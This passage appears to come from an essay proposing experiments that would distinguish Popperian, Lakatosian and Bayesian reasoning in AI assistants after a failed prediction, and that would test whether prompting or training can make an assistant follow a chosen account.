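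The failed prediction needs the most care. Popper wanted a refutation to be reproducible, so the case should state that a second laboratory got the same result and that nobody has a testable repair. It should also state that the theory has no successful rival, because an assistant that follows Lakatos would otherwise have a reason to abandon the theory. A Bayesian assistant's response depends on how credible the auxiliary assumptions are. With Dorling's figures for the moon, which give the auxiliary assumption a credence of 0.6, credence in the theory barely falls from 0.9. If the auxiliary assumption's credence is raised to 0.999, credence in the theory falls to 0.30. Running both versions would help to distinguish the Bayesian assistant from the follower of Lakatos, which should protect the theory's core in both.

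The same experiment could show whether anyone can make an assistant follow a chosen account. Researchers would run it before and after changing the prompt, the scaffold or the training. An instruction to reason as a Bayesian would have worked if the assistant ignored the experiment's first three changes and lowered its credence by the right amount after the fourth. The researchers would need to test topics that weren't in the training, because Igoe and colleagues found that some skills in judging evidence didn't carry over to a new area of biology. The intervention would have failed if the laboratory's name changed the assistant's answers as much as the other features did, whatever philosophy the assistant claimed to follow.
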